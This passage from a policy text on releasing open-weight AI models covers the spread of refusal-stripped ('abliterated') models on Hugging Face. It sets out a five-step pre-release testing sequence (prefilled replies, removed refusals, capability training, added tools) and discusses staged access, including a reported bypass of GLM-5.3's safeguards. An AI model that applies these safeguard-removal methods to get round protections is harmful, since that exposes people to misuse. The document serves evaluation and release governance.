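Even if few people bother to remove a model's refusals, many others can download the result. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face that someone had altered to remove safeguards between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, an average of 2.4 for each original. The compressed copies are easier to run on ordinary computers and remain available if Hugging Face removes the original.

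Removing refusals has also become easier. In late 2025, a new tool reduced the process to a single command. The number of new altered models per month rose from about 89 before its release to about 338 afterwards.

These figures overstate the number of dangerous models. They count repositories (pages with files to download), and several repositories can hold the same weights. About 41% of the repositories were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the largest ones. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses.

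Modified versions of the newest models circulate too. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader was still offering an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro and another altered GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

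Hugging Face bans models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. The rule is hard to apply to models with their refusals removed, because removing refusals does not prove such a purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Transformer that the tool simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the models to everyone.

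For a developer planning a release, the number of malicious users matters less than how easily they can get an altered copy.

### A sequence of tests before release

A developer can test a model in five steps, each giving the tester more of what an attacker could have after release. Before starting, the developer should write down which attackers it is considering and which results would stop the release. This makes it harder to relax the standard after an unwelcome result. Zhang compares the practice to registering the plan for a medical trial in advance.

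The scores below are hypothetical. They show the share of difficult tasks in a dangerous field that the model completes.

| Step | What the tester uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. As served | The guarded service | 2% |
| 2. Weights alone | The original weights, with any prompt or settings | 15% |
| 3. Refusals removed | An abliterated or fine-tuned copy | 40% |
| 4. Capability-trained | The same copy after specialist training | 48% |
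| 5. With tools | The trained copy with search, code and a good scaffold | 60% |

Suppose the developer has set a ceiling of 50%, and the best open model already available scores 55% after the same treatment. The release would add only 5 percentage points to what attackers can do, so a marginal test might allow it even though the new model exceeds the absolute ceiling. Someone who looked only at the guarded service would have seen 2% and missed the problem.

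**As served.** By the lower-bound argument, a high score here is already a reason to stop, while a low score settles very little.

When testing the weights alone, testers should prefill replies, change the system prompt and repeat failed requests. If the model then gives dangerous help, anyone who can run it will be able to get that help without modifying the weights. If it still refuses, testers have learned something about its refusals, but they don't know whether it is able to give that help.

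The test with refusals removed deserves the most weight for ordinary misuse, since altered copies of the model are likely to circulate. The tester should try several ways of removing refusals and check each edited copy for damage. A low score from an undamaged copy is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a high score means the developer can't rely on refusals to justify the release.

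The 8 points that **capability training** adds in the example matter mainly for attackers with data, expertise and computing power. If the model crosses the ceiling only after very expensive training, fewer people could do the work, but any of them could publish the resulting model. Testing after capability training also shows whether an attacker can restore knowledge that the developer filtered out.

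Testers should give tools to the copy from step 3 as well as to the trained copy, because many people who can't train a model can still connect one to a search engine. Tools will keep improving after release, so a score just below the ceiling leaves too little margin.

The developer can stop testing as soon as a result crosses the ceiling, but should not stop because an early result is reassuring. It needs to test the exact weights it intends to publish. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release.

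### What staged access adds

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model to selected testers, then to approved users, then to the public through an API. Each stage can reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans, and gives defenders time to prepare.

Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*. It published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

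Those two weeks gave partners an early look at the model but left little time to fix any flaws they might find. Restrictions on the hosted version don't apply to the published weights. Fasano and colleagues later bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards, which shows that the staged release had not produced durable ones.

Staged access is most informative when some testers receive the weights, because testers cannot fully carry out steps 2 to 5 through an API. A developer could let trusted evaluators run those tests on secure machines if it can prevent them from copying the weights.

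A developer can keep several of a model's layers on its server and let users run the rest on their own devices. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers might reconstruct the missing layers, and that the constant communication between device and server slows the model down. Another method lets people use an encrypted model, but current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion.

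Staged access also preserves only some of the benefits of openness. Researchers can study the model, but hospitals can't run it privately and nobody gets a permanent copy. This may be a reasonable compromise for a model in the yellow zone while the developer completes the tests. If the model turns out to exceed the ceiling, the developer can keep it behind an API or withdraw it.
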